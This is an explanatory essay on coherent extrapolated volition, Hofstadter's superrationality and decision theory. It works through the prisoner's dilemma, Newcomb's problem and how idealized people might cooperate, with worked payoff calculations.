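# Coherent extrapolated volition, superrationality and the prisoner's dilemma

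## The dilemma, extrapolated volition and the argument that joins them

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a very advanced artificial intelligence should aim at. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that such an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the people they wish to be, rather than on their literal requests or a list of principles from its programmers. The prisoner's dilemma is an older puzzle from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

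The two subjects are connected by the question of whether idealized people would cooperate. Some theorists hold that thoughtful players who know they think alike would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though many real players defect. If the better-informed, more reflective people in Yudkowsky's proposal would become such players, an AI that served them would aim at something other than what people actually do.

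### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. To explain it to psychologists, Albert Tucker added the story that gave it its name, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each of them freedom for testifying against the other. Douglas Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, thought a different story clearer. You arrange a secret trade with a dealer you will never meet or deal with again. Each of you agrees to leave a full bag at one spot in a forest and pick up the other's bag at another, but either of you could leave an empty bag instead.

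Hofstadter's standard version of the game, which follows the political scientist Robert Axelrod, has these payoffs. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the other player defects, you get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gets you more in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. The other player faces the same payoffs and can reason the same way. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

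Defecting has the higher expected payoff however likely you think the other player is to cooperate. Let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 3*p* on average, and defecting is worth 5*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defecting is better by 1 + *p*, which is never less than 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument requires each player to know only his or her own payoffs. It also assumes that *p* is the same in both sums, because dominance reasoning holds the other player's choice fixed while you compare your own two options. Defenders of cooperation reject this assumption when the players think alike.

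Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome where neither player can gain by changing only their own move. A player who switched to cooperating would get 0 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

Whatever the exact payoffs, a game is a prisoner's dilemma if a lone defector does best, mutual cooperation comes second, mutual defection third, and a lone cooperator does worst. For repeated play, Hofstadter adds the condition that players must not do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. The payoffs in the table meet this condition, since alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5 per round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

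The game discussed here is one-shot, so the players have no later rounds in which to reward or punish each other. Repetition gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate, because defecting now can lose them a payoff of 3 in many later rounds. In Flood and Dresher's first experiment, two of their colleagues played a hundred rounds and did not simply defect throughout. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented on a draft of Flood's report that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round.

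### Decision and volition

Yudkowsky introduces extrapolated volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's *decision* and box B his *volition*, because Fred wanted the diamond and would have asked for box B had he known where it was. Giving Fred box A would not help him, even though he asked for it.

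That case is easy because learning about the boxes would change Fred so little. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what this Fred would want the code of a friendly AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and today's Fred might not recognize the man he would become. But some of his present wishes bear on the question. Even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is, he would not want anyone to build a machine that fills the solar system with them.

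Yudkowsky calls the procedure for extrapolating a person "the dynamic" and admits that he can specify it only in outline. In principle, it estimates how your opinions would change if you gained new knowledge, thought for a year, or had fifty more years to grow up. The extrapolated people are the idealized versions of real people that this procedure models. The AI has to predict what they would want, with whatever confidence the evidence allows, but it doesn't have to create them.

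Four conditions describe how they differ from us. The first is that we "knew more", as in the example of Fred and the diamond. The second is that we "thought faster". Yudkowsky's example is someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but who would see and prefer a much simpler way after another week's thought. He extends the phrase to include thinking smarter as well as longer.

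The condition that we were "more the people we wished we were" applies to motives. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. Fred's real motive is hatred, and his explanation is a rationalization. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to be free of it. Without the hatred, he would be horrified at his own plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. He distinguishes the *human*, what we are, from the *humane*, what we wish we were, and wants the extrapolation to capture the humane.

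Finally, we are to imagine that we "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky says people do not form their wishes alone, so the extrapolation has to model how they would affect one another. He wants this partly for accuracy and partly because some of what makes people nicer comes from other people.

In 2004 Yudkowsky presented these conditions in what he called poetic terms. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and drier entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, lists three core directions in which to extrapolate an individual. The first is more knowledge. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring the lemonade because your friend would ask for it if they could see inside. The second is considering more arguments and judging them better. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a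 long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. The third is more self-knowledge, with some added self-control. A campaigner who wants green shoes outlawed, supposedly out of kindness, might drop the cause on seeing how much of it was bitterness toward people who wear them.

### Coherence, spread, muddle and distance

Extrapolating each person still leaves billions of volitions, and they will conflict. CEV has the AI act where they agree. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions, with no strong disagreement against it. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a weak and confused preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a firm and clear preference of 10 percent. He also wants coherence to be easier to block than to create. The name "coherent extrapolated volition" does not imply that people's volitions will turn out coherent.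 Yudkowsky explains, in a remark quoted on the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, that the AI should act only on the parts that are coherent and keep options open elsewhere. For example, if nearly everyone, on reflection, wanted not to be turned into paperclips, but no amount of reflection produced agreement about pizza toppings, the AI would prevent people from being turned into paperclips and would not interfere with their choice of toppings.

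Three further terms describe what can go wrong with an extrapolated wish. Yudkowsky calls them ad hoc, but they help describe how far an idealized person differs from a real one.

*Spread* is unpredictability in your volition. If the best available forecast gives a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition is spread over wanting one and not wanting one.

*Muddle* is self-contradiction: given the banana you would not want it, and denied the banana you would complain.

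*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. Your actual decision is at distance zero. At short distance, you would readily agree with the wish once it was explained. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect. At long distance, you would find the wish incomprehensible rather than outrageous.

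All three reduce how much the AI should act on a wish, and they weaken requests to do something faster than requests not to. Yudkowsky imagines that our far-off selves will probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we cannot grasp. That would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but a decent reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the paper, he reconsiders where these rules belong. He wants CEV to be a starting procedure that can rewrite itself, and worries that fixed rules about coherence and influence would make a needed rewrite too difficult. He keeps them mainly as features of a world that people might choose to live in.

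### From Fred's boxes to the dilemma

Suppose Fred plays the game from the table once, against a stranger. He reads the payoffs correctly, follows the dominance argument and defects. The diamond example doesn't settle whether his volition differs from his decision here too. Fred asked for the wrong box because he lacked a fact, but in the game he may understand the table perfectly. If an extrapolated Fred would cooperate, the difference must come from what he knows about the other player, how he reasons or what he cares about.

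Yudkowsky's paper doesn't address how extrapolated people would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another. He mentions the dilemma twice, both times when discussing the people who build AI. He says a determined altruist can always find a way to cooperate, and he hopes that programmers and rival projects will do so instead of fighting over the design.

One can nevertheless draw on existing work to argue that they would cooperate and that this makes a difference to the AI. The argument below is a reconstruction from parts that Yudkowsky, Hofstadter and others each supply or defend, and someone can hold one part without accepting the rest.

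(1) *Extrapolation changes how people reason about choices, as well as what they know and want.* Yudkowsky comes close to saying this. He writes that CEV extrapolates "the human psychology of decision-making", including moral argument, emotion and everything else that changes our choices, and he earlier counts thinking smarter as part of "thought faster". The premise is false if extrapolated people have better information and better wishes but still reason from these to a choice as they do now.

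(2) *The reasoning it leads to is superrational, or like functional decision theory.* Superrationality, which Hofstadter (1985) proposed in *Metamagical Themas*, is the rule that players who know they reason alike should choose the act that is best if they all choose it. In the table, such players compare 3 with 1 and cooperate. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, you judge an act by what would follow if your decision procedure gave that output everywhere it is run. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes in a review of FDT that it recommends staying silent, and so cooperating, in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin.

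Arbital describes this kind of reasoning within CEV in one passage, about a safeguard that would let the extrapolated volition of the AI project's contributors veto the result for humanity as a whole. Extrapolated people who worried about the veto might adjust what they want so that the result would pass. The passage proposes removing this worry from the extrapolation, so that the check does not exert "a UDT influence" on it (UDT is updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT). The precaution makes sense only if extrapolated people might reason this way, but it does not show that they would. Premise 2 is false if people who knew more and reflected longer would settle on dominance reasoning, or would still disagree about which reasoning is right.

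(3) *Extrapolated people are similar enough, or visible enough to one another, for that reasoning to recommend cooperation.* Superrationality and FDT recommend cooperating only with some opponents. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes the case for cooperating with a "sufficiently similar opponent", whose cooperation your own makes more likely. Visibility can also support cooperation. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) study a one-shot dilemma between computer programs that can read each other's source code, so each can examine how the other will decide before making its own choice. This premise is false if extrapolated people remain so different, and so opaque to one another, that one person's choice is no useful guide to another's.

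(4) *Their preferences still form a prisoner's dilemma.* The numbers in the table must represent everything a player cares about, and dollar amounts may not. Someone who would rather both players got $3 than take $5 and leave a stranger with nothing does not have the preferences that make defection dominant. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, complained that the usual stories tell people to pretend to be entirely selfish, which people with a sense of fairness cannot really do. To get a real dilemma, he replaced the stranger with a machine that cares only about paperclips and put human lives at stake for the other player. The premise is false if extrapolation makes people care enough about fairness, or about each other, that they no longer prefer to be the lone defector.

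If premises 1 to 4 hold, extrapolated people cooperate with one another in a one-shot dilemma because of how they reason. Without premise 4, they might cooperate just as reliably out of kindness, in which case superrationality would not be needed to explain their cooperation.

(5) *Real people behave differently.* When Hofstadter offered twenty friends a one-shot game with this payoff table, in dollars, five of the first seven whose answers he recounts defected, and one of the two cooperators had flipped a coin. A few of one writer's friends don't represent humanity, but their answers illustrate the kind of gap the argument needs between what people do and what their extrapolated versions would do. The premise is false if real people already cooperate in such dilemmas about as much as their extrapolated versions would.

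Given that gap, the target, meaning the output of the extrapolation that the AI is to serve, departs from people's actual strategic behavior.

(6) *The departure matters for what the AI should do.* Suppose an AI has to play on behalf of the real Fred against a real stranger who has not been extrapolated. If the AI copies Fred's decision and defects, he gets 5 or 1, depending on the stranger's move. If it copies his extrapolated self and cooperates, he gets 3 or 0. The example assumes that an AI serving Fred's volition should copy the move his extrapolated self would make against other extrapolated people. This is a further assumption, beyond wanting for Fred what that self would want for him. Also, not every difference between Fred and his extrapolated self would affect what an AI following CEV does, since it acts only where many volitions cohere and is more cautious the further the extrapolated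 self is from the real person. Premise 6 is false if nothing the AI should do for real people depends on how their extrapolated selves would play.

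## Superrationality and the claim that reason gives everyone the same answer

Hofstadter offers a reason to think that people who reasoned better would cooperate, which premise 2 requires. He claims that cooperating in a one-shot dilemma is the correct answer, and that clear thinkers can reach it without relying on kindness. He made this argument in his June 1983 *Scientific American* column and reprinted it in 1985 with a postscript in which he admits some doubts.

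The basic idea was older. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces it to a 1966 book by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who did not press it strongly and later favored a different solution. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) also says Rapoport may have been the first to make this argument, and that Hofstadter made it independently for games with many players.

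### From one correct answer to cooperation

Hofstadter starts with players who decide by reasoning alone. They want to get as much money as they can for themselves, and they set aside guilt and morality. They all face the same payoffs, and each knows that the others are in the same position.

Hofstadter says that a valid argument must persuade everyone who can follow it. In his example, a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California each divide 507 by 13 and both get 39, although neither influences the other. Likewise, he argues, if reasoning determines what to do in the dilemma, it gives every player the same answer. Otherwise the answer would be a matter of taste. So either all rational players cooperate or all of them defect.

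This leaves only two of the four outcomes in the table, 3 each or 1 each, because the payoffs of 5 and 0 require the players to choose differently. A player who wants more money prefers 3 and therefore cooperates. The other player cooperates for the same reason.

Later writers have made the argument more formal. *Superrational types* (2018) restricts it to games in which all players have the same actions available, and to outcomes where they all choose the same one. In a symmetric game they then all get the same payoff, so the action that is best for one is best for everyone. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) describes superrational thinkers as people who begin by assuming that there is only one rational strategy and then use logic to find it. Hofstadter's argument depends on this assumption, but he does not first prove that the dilemma has a single rational answer.

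He knows that to many people this sounds like a belief in magic, as if your choice could change someone else's. To show that it isn't, he imagines that the other players' answers are already on your desk in sealed envelopes. You may think that you might as well defect, since nothing you do now can change those answers. But if that reasoning convinces you, you should expect that it convinced the other players too, and that their envelopes contain D's, for defect.

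Now suppose the envelopes contain other people's answers to 507 divided by 13. You hurriedly write 49, then check it and correct it to 39. The correction changes your belief about the other answers, but not the answers. Hofstadter thinks a player who switches from defecting to cooperating should revise their beliefs about the other players in the same way.

This works only if the players are rational and each relies on the others being rational, on the others relying on everyone else being rational, and so on without end. Hofstadter calls people in this position superrational. He defines superrational thinkers, in an openly circular way, as those who take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers. He thinks they only have to see that the situation is symmetric, and that they will therefore all reach the same conclusion, rather than work through an infinite series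 of thoughts about one another's thoughts.

Because of this condition, superrationality recommends cooperating only with some opponents. A reader commenting on *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post that defends the symmetry argument, points out that if you cooperate with anyone who claims to reason as you do, someone can make that claim falsely and then defect.

### Using the same odds

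Two players could also follow the same strategy by cooperating with the same probability. For example, each might toss a coin and cooperate if it lands heads. Hofstadter therefore checks whether cooperating with some probability less than 1 would be better than cooperating for certain.

Let *p* be the probability with which each player cooperates. When *p* appeared earlier, in the dominance argument, it belonged to the other player alone and stayed fixed while you compared your options. Here both players use the same *p*, so changing it changes the odds for both. They toss their coins separately, which gives four possible results:

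- Both cooperate, with probability *p*², and you get 3.
- Only you defect, with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and you get 5.
- Only you cooperate, also with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and you get 0.
- Both defect, with probability (1 − *p*)², and you get 1.

Your expected payoff is therefore 3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)², which simplifies to 1 + 3*p* − *p*². This is 1 when *p* is 0, 2.25 when the players toss fair coins, and 3 when *p* is 1. Its slope, 3 − 2*p*, is positive from 0 to 1, so the players do best by cooperating for certain.

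That result depends on the payoffs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, randomizing cannot give both players more than cooperating with certainty if the payoffs meet the condition Hofstadter sets for repeated play. The payoffs in the table meet it. If the lone defector got more than 6 and the other payoffs stayed the same, players who had to use the same odds of cooperating would do better by sometimes defecting. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* reports the same pattern, with full cooperation when the temptation to defect is low and a mixture when it is high.

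In some games, players who reason alike have to randomize. Hofstadter imagines a trillionaire who writes to twenty people and offers a billion dollars to whoever replies, provided that exactly one person does. Nobody wins if they all reply or if they all stay silent. The superrational solution is for each of them to roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if one particular number comes up. The chance that someone wins is then somewhat more than one in three. The players all follow the same rule, but one of them may get a billion dollars and the rest nothing.

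He tried a similar problem on his readers by announcing a lottery with a prize of $1 million divided by the total number of entries. Readers could claim as many entries as they liked by writing the number on a postcard. He guessed that 10,000 people would think about it seriously, and calculated that each should enter once with a probability of about 1 in 6,667. If they had all done so, he would have received one or two postcards, but more than 2,000 arrived. Some readers claimed numbers of entries too large to write out in full, so the prize shrank to practically nothing.

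Hal Finney, a programmer, was one of the readers who followed the superrational rule. He picked a random number to decide whether to enter, and based on the result he did not. Finney (2006) tells this story in *Superrationality*, a mailing list post, after explaining why he thinks Hofstadter's argument is wrong.

### The letter to twenty friends

For the prisoner's dilemma itself, Hofstadter sent a letter by special delivery to twenty friends around the United States. Each was to reply with a single letter, C or D, which would count as their move against each of the other nineteen. *Scientific American* would pay them in dollars according to the usual table. A player's winnings therefore depended on how many people cooperated:

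| Players who cooperate | Players who defect | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | $57 | – |
| 19 | 1 | $54 | $95 |
| 11 | 9 | $30 | $63 |
| 6 | 14 | $15 | $43 |
| 0 | 20 | – | $19 |

He told them to get as much money as they could for themselves, and not to worry about getting more than the others. They were not to consult anyone or count on sharing the winnings later. He asked them to telephone him the same day with their answer and a short explanation. In a postscript, he asked them to consider whether their choice would change if everyone else had already replied.

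Hofstadter hoped all twenty players would cooperate and expected that at least a majority would. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator got $15.

Several defectors gave the dominance argument. David Policansky compared the choice to pressing one of two buttons, knowing only that button D always pays more. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate and lost sleep over it, but could not find a justification. He reasoned that his choice would not affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat the other choices as fixed, and then D was best. Robert Axelrod, known for his work on how cooperation succeeds in repeated dilemmas, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round.

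Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical puzzles, was less confident and defected with regret. He said he would choose D to maximize his money and C to maximize his satisfaction, but he did not know which was rational. Each guess about what the other players would do seemed to call for a different response, which they would anticipate in turn.

Scott Buresh came closest to Hofstadter's way of thinking. He assumed that everyone went through the same mental process as he did, and he noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he concluded that six or seven of the twenty would cooperate. He then worked out that he would make about three times as much by defecting against such a group, so he defected. When Hofstadter told him that most of the others were defecting too, Buresh was angry with them.

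Hofstadter criticizes Buresh for stopping his reasoning too soon. Buresh used his own mind as a guide to what other people would do, but he didn't consider that people who thought like him would also make his final calculation. And because defecting is the dominant choice, that calculation would have favored it no matter how many cooperators he had started with.

The cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter quotes did not use his argument either, and he says they cooperated "for the wrong reasons". The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better spending $3 he had gained by cooperating than $10 gained by defecting. Charles Brenner did not want an international magazine to identify him as a defector. Chris Morgan saw no way to predict the others and tossed a coin. Dennett and Brenner also cared about something besides the prize money, so their choices are evidence about conscience and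 reputation rather than support for superrationality.

The experiment did not cleanly test how superrational people behave. In his letter, Hofstadter called the recipients very bright, but he did not tell them that everyone would decide by reason alone and knew that the others would too. He later wished he had included a paragraph saying so. The replies do show that intelligent people do not readily arrive at his argument on their own.

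The winnings also don't settle who reasoned correctly. Each defector received $43, less than the $57 that everyone would have received if all had cooperated. But if the other nineteen choices had stayed the same, a single defector who switched to cooperating would have received $18 instead of $43, and a single cooperator who switched to defecting would have received $39 instead of $15. Hofstadter and his friends disagreed about which comparison a player should make.

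### The symmetry fallacy

In a review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the game theorist Ken Binmore calls the symmetry argument a fallacy and credits Rapoport with inventing it. The objection is that the argument confuses what the players will do with what they could do. Two rational players who are certain to choose alike can each still make either move, and to judge a move you have to ask what you would get by making it. If the other player is going to cooperate, you would get 5 by defecting, even if you are so similar to the other player that you won't in fact defect. The comparison should therefore include the unequal outcomes, though they may never happen.

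Hofstadter's arithmetic example can help explain the objection. If the schoolgirl slips and writes 49, the schoolboy will still write 39. People who reason correctly get the same answer, but it doesn't follow that when one of them makes a mistake, the other will make it too. If defecting is rational, a rational opponent will defect, and you would get 0 by cooperating.

One could reply that some players are so alike that they would even make the same mistakes. Critics say that such players are not choosing independently and so are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because there is in effect one player, who chooses between a payoff of 3 and a payoff of 1.

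Howard considers this objection in a model where computer programs read each other's code before they play, as in the later work by LaVictoire and colleagues. One type of program cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against all other programs. Suppose five programs of this type and five that always defect all play one another once, for the payoffs in the table. Each program of the first type earns 3 from each of its four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, a total of 17, while each program that always defects earns 9. To show that the players needn't be the same individual, Howard describes programs that compare only the part of their code that handles the dilemma. These could differ in every other respect and still cooperate.

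This is a good answer to the claim that only one player is left. It is weaker support for Hofstadter, because Howard's programs inspect each other's code before they move. Howard deliberately uses this knowledge in place of the assumption that the players are rational. Hofstadter's friends had no such knowledge, and he thought reasoning alone should have been enough for them to cooperate.

### Why the one answer might be to defect

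You can accept that the dilemma has exactly one rational answer and still conclude that the answer is to defect. Finney argues that dominance rules out cooperation for any rational player, so both players defect and get 1 each. They have still made the same choice, as Hofstadter says rational players must. In Finney's view, Hofstadter was right about that but ignored the other requirements on what the choice could be.

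Finney gives more weight to economists' rejection of superrationality and Hofstadter's failure to persuade his own friends. These are reasons for caution, but unlike his logical objection, they don't identify an error in the argument. He also remembers that people commonly responded to Hofstadter's reasoning by agreeing with everything up to the last step, then saying they would defect because the other player was going to cooperate. This response reflects a real difference, since of the two candidate answers, only mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium.

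Hofstadter replies with a story about two concerts. You and your friend Jane have almost identical taste in music. You both want to hear concert A, but you are also curious about a violinist at concert B, so you wish Jane would go to B and tell you about it. Her opinion would be valuable because her taste is so close to yours, but for the same reason she will go to concert A. You have a similar problem if you plan to defect against a player you expect to cooperate. You expected them to cooperate because the two of you reason alike, so if your reasoning now leads you to defect, you should expect theirs to do the same.

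The reply shows that you can't expect to get 5 against someone who reasons just as you do. But a player who follows the dominance argument already expects the other to defect too, leaving each with 1. Both sides can agree that players who reason alike will choose alike. They still disagree about Hofstadter's next step, which is to judge each move by what would happen if everyone made it. He considers this legitimate because the others will reach whatever conclusion you reach. His critics answer that your choice doesn't affect the others' reasoning, so you should compare your moves with theirs held fixed.

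The claim also assumes that reason provides an answer at all. Bob Wolf, a mathematician specializing in logic, told Hofstadter that the dilemma was a paradox with no rational solution, and that he would therefore choose D. Hofstadter objected that Wolf could not deny that logic gave an answer and then use logic to arrive at one. He is right to question Wolf's "therefore", but he does not show that the dilemma has a solution. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* defends cooperation but acknowledges that if both players can predict each other perfectly and each plans to do the opposite of what the other does, their predictions never settle. The post concludes that game theory's ideal of unlimited reasoning power is incoherent, and instead applies the symmetry argument to players whose powers are very great but limited.

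By 1985, Hofstadter was less certain that he had a proof. His friends could follow the argument and see some merit in it, but still felt it was wrong. He wondered whether his faith in the argument was like believing the sentence "This sentence is true", which one can consistently call true or false. He also wondered whether the one-shot dilemma might be undecidable in the logic developed so far, so that people could add the rationality of cooperating as a new axiom, like the parallel postulate in geometry.

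Hofstadter imagined two kinds of society on other planets, one where people think it rational to cooperate in a one-shot dilemma with others who think so too, and one where people think it rational to defect against anyone. Each finds its own view obvious. He guessed that the cooperating societies would survive and the others would destroy themselves, and he was willing to treat survival as a test of good logic. But a habit of reasoning can help a society survive even if reason doesn't require each member to follow it in a single game. The logician Raymond Smullyan told Hofstadter that he would defect even against his own clone, although he granted that the problem was probably harder than either of them suspected.

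If superrationality needs an extra axiom, people can reject that axiom without making a mistake in their reasoning. Extrapolated people might then know far more than we do, think for much longer, and still disagree about whether to cooperate. Premise 2 would need support other than the claim that reason gives everyone the same answer.

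## What causal, evidential and functional decision theory tell similar players to do

You might expect another player to choose as you do because they are your twin or a copy of you, or because you had the same teachers, even if you don't believe that reason gives everyone the same answer. Decision theorists disagree about whether this expectation should affect your choice, and their work can help support premise 2 even if Hofstadter's argument fails. Much of their debate is about Newcomb's problem, whose connection to cooperation isn't obvious at first.

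### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already made her prediction and left. If she predicted that you would take only the opaque box, she put $1 million in it. Otherwise, she left it empty.

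People who take only the opaque box nearly always find the million and average $990,000, while people who take both usually find the opaque box empty and average $11,000. That seems a good reason to take one box. But dominance reasoning again favors two boxes, because your choice now can't change whether the million is there, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both.

### The dilemma as a pair of Newcomb problems

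The philosopher David Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. In his example, each of two prisoners can take or leave $1,000. Each also gets $1 million, but only if the other leaves the $1,000. If both leave it, they get $1 million each, and if both take it, they get $1,000 each. If only one takes it, that prisoner gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which taking the $1,000 is defecting.

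From your side, the prisoner's dilemma is almost Newcomb's problem. You can take a guaranteed $1,000, and you might also get $1 million, but you can't affect whether you do. The only difference is that the million depends on the other prisoner's choice instead of a prediction of yours.

Lewis removes this difference in steps. The predictor doesn't have to act before you do, as long as your choice doesn't affect the prediction. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process whose result could be used to predict your choice. An ideal process would be to put a replica of you in the same situation and see what it does. Even an imperfect replica provides some evidence of what you will do, and the easiest one to find is another person in your position, such as the other prisoner.

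The other prisoner can be a very poor replica of you. Lewis calculates that the two ways of reasoning conflict if you think their choice will match yours more than 50.05 percent of the time, averaging over your two possible choices.

Not every prisoner's dilemma fits this description exactly. In Lewis's version, defecting always adds $1,000. With the payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0, defecting adds 2 if the other player cooperates but only 1 if the other player defects. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel argues in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* (1991) that only some prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems. Dominance and evidence can still conflict with the standard payoffs, but the replica must be much better than in Lewis's version.

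Lewis would defect because of the dominance argument. He would take the $1,000 however reliable the process was, and even if he were certain that the other prisoner would do the same.

The philosopher John Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw*, thought Lewis had failed to accept the force of his own points. Leslie imagines that the other half of the universe contains your exact double. If you throw a stone at a bird, your double throws one at another bird. You don't cause the second throw, but you make certain that it happens, which Leslie calls "quasi-causing" it. He thinks that if you want both birds dead, quasi-causing the second throw is as good as causing it.

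### Playing against an exact copy

Causal, evidential and functional decision theory (CDT, EDT and FDT) all recommend the act with the highest expected payoff. An act's expected payoff is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability if you perform the act. The theories differ on what "if you perform the act" means. In the formulas below, which simplify those of Yudkowsky and Soares, *V* is your payoff, *a* is an act and E is the expected value.

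Under EDT, you choose the act *a* with the highest E(*V* | *a*), which is the *V* you should expect after learning that you do *a*.

Under CDT, you choose the act with the highest E(*V* | do(*a*)). The "do" operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that you imagine setting your act to *a* from outside and update only what the act causes. Everything else stays as it was, even if it is normally correlated with the act.

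Under FDT, you choose the act *a* with the highest E(*V* | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*)), where FDT(*x*) is your decision procedure's output given *x*, the situation you observe. You imagine setting that output to *a*, then update everything that depends on it, including what happens wherever someone else runs or accurately predicts the same procedure.

Suppose you and an exact copy of yourself play the standard dilemma in separate rooms, and you both know that you reason the same way. In the calculation that holds your copy's choice fixed, let *p* be the probability that your copy cooperates.

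| Theory | Expected payoff if you cooperate | Expected payoff if you defect | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |
| CDT | 3*p* | 1 + 4*p* | Defect |
| FDT | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |

The row for CDT repeats the dominance argument. Causal decision theorists know that the copy will do whatever they do, but they don't think this should affect their choice. Someone who has decided to defect by this reasoning expects the copy to defect too, giving a payoff of 1, and believes that cooperating would have given them 0.

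EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating, but for different reasons. An evidential decision theorist cooperates because cooperating is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. A functional decision theorist treats the choice as the answer to a calculation that both players are carrying out. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the players to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one adds 6,288 and 1,048 and shows 7,336, you can infer what the other will show for the same sum, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behavior of two physical systems that compute the same function *subjunctively depends* on that function. The colors of two calculators that both happen to be pink don't depend on each other in this way, because buying a green one instead would not have changed the other's color.

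Yudkowsky and Soares's account helps with the objection that one of Hofstadter's pupils can slip without the other slipping too. They can accept this, since a cosmic ray that disturbs one calculator leaves the other alone. But they ask what would follow if your procedure led to a different choice while working properly, not through a slip, and they think your copy would then make that choice too.

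They reject the dominance argument for the same reason. In their view, holding your copy's choice fixed while you change your own is like imagining that a working calculator gives 3,159 for that sum when the right answer is still 7,336. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that causal decision theorists only have to imagine something possible. When they ask what would happen if you took one box in Newcomb's problem, they suppose that your decision process leads you to take one box. They can likewise suppose that it leads you to cooperate with your copy. Causal decision theorists disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether to suppose that the copy's decision changes as well.

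### How similar the other player must be

An exact copy is certain to match you. Now suppose that the other player matches your move with probability *q*, whichever move you make.

If you cooperate, you get 3 when the other player matches you, which happens with probability *q*, and 0 otherwise, so you expect 3*q*. If you defect, you get 1 when the other player matches you and 5 otherwise, so you expect *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating is better when 3*q* is greater than 5 − 4*q*, which is when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

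This is much higher than Lewis's 50.05 percent, but both figures come from the same formula. The gap between a lone defector's payoff and a lone cooperator's is divided by the sum of that gap and the gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The standard payoffs give 5/(5 + 2), and Lewis's give 1,001,000/(1,001,000 + 999,000), or 0.5005. The result is always below 1 because players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. So in every prisoner's dilemma, some imperfect degree of matching is enough to make cooperating better by this calculation.

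The evidential case for cooperating requires that the other player tend to match you whichever move you make. A high rate of agreement is not enough to make your choices correlated. Suppose nine people in ten would cooperate whatever you do. If you cooperate, your choices will match 90 percent of the time. But your choice is no evidence of theirs, so you expect a payoff of 2.7 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting.

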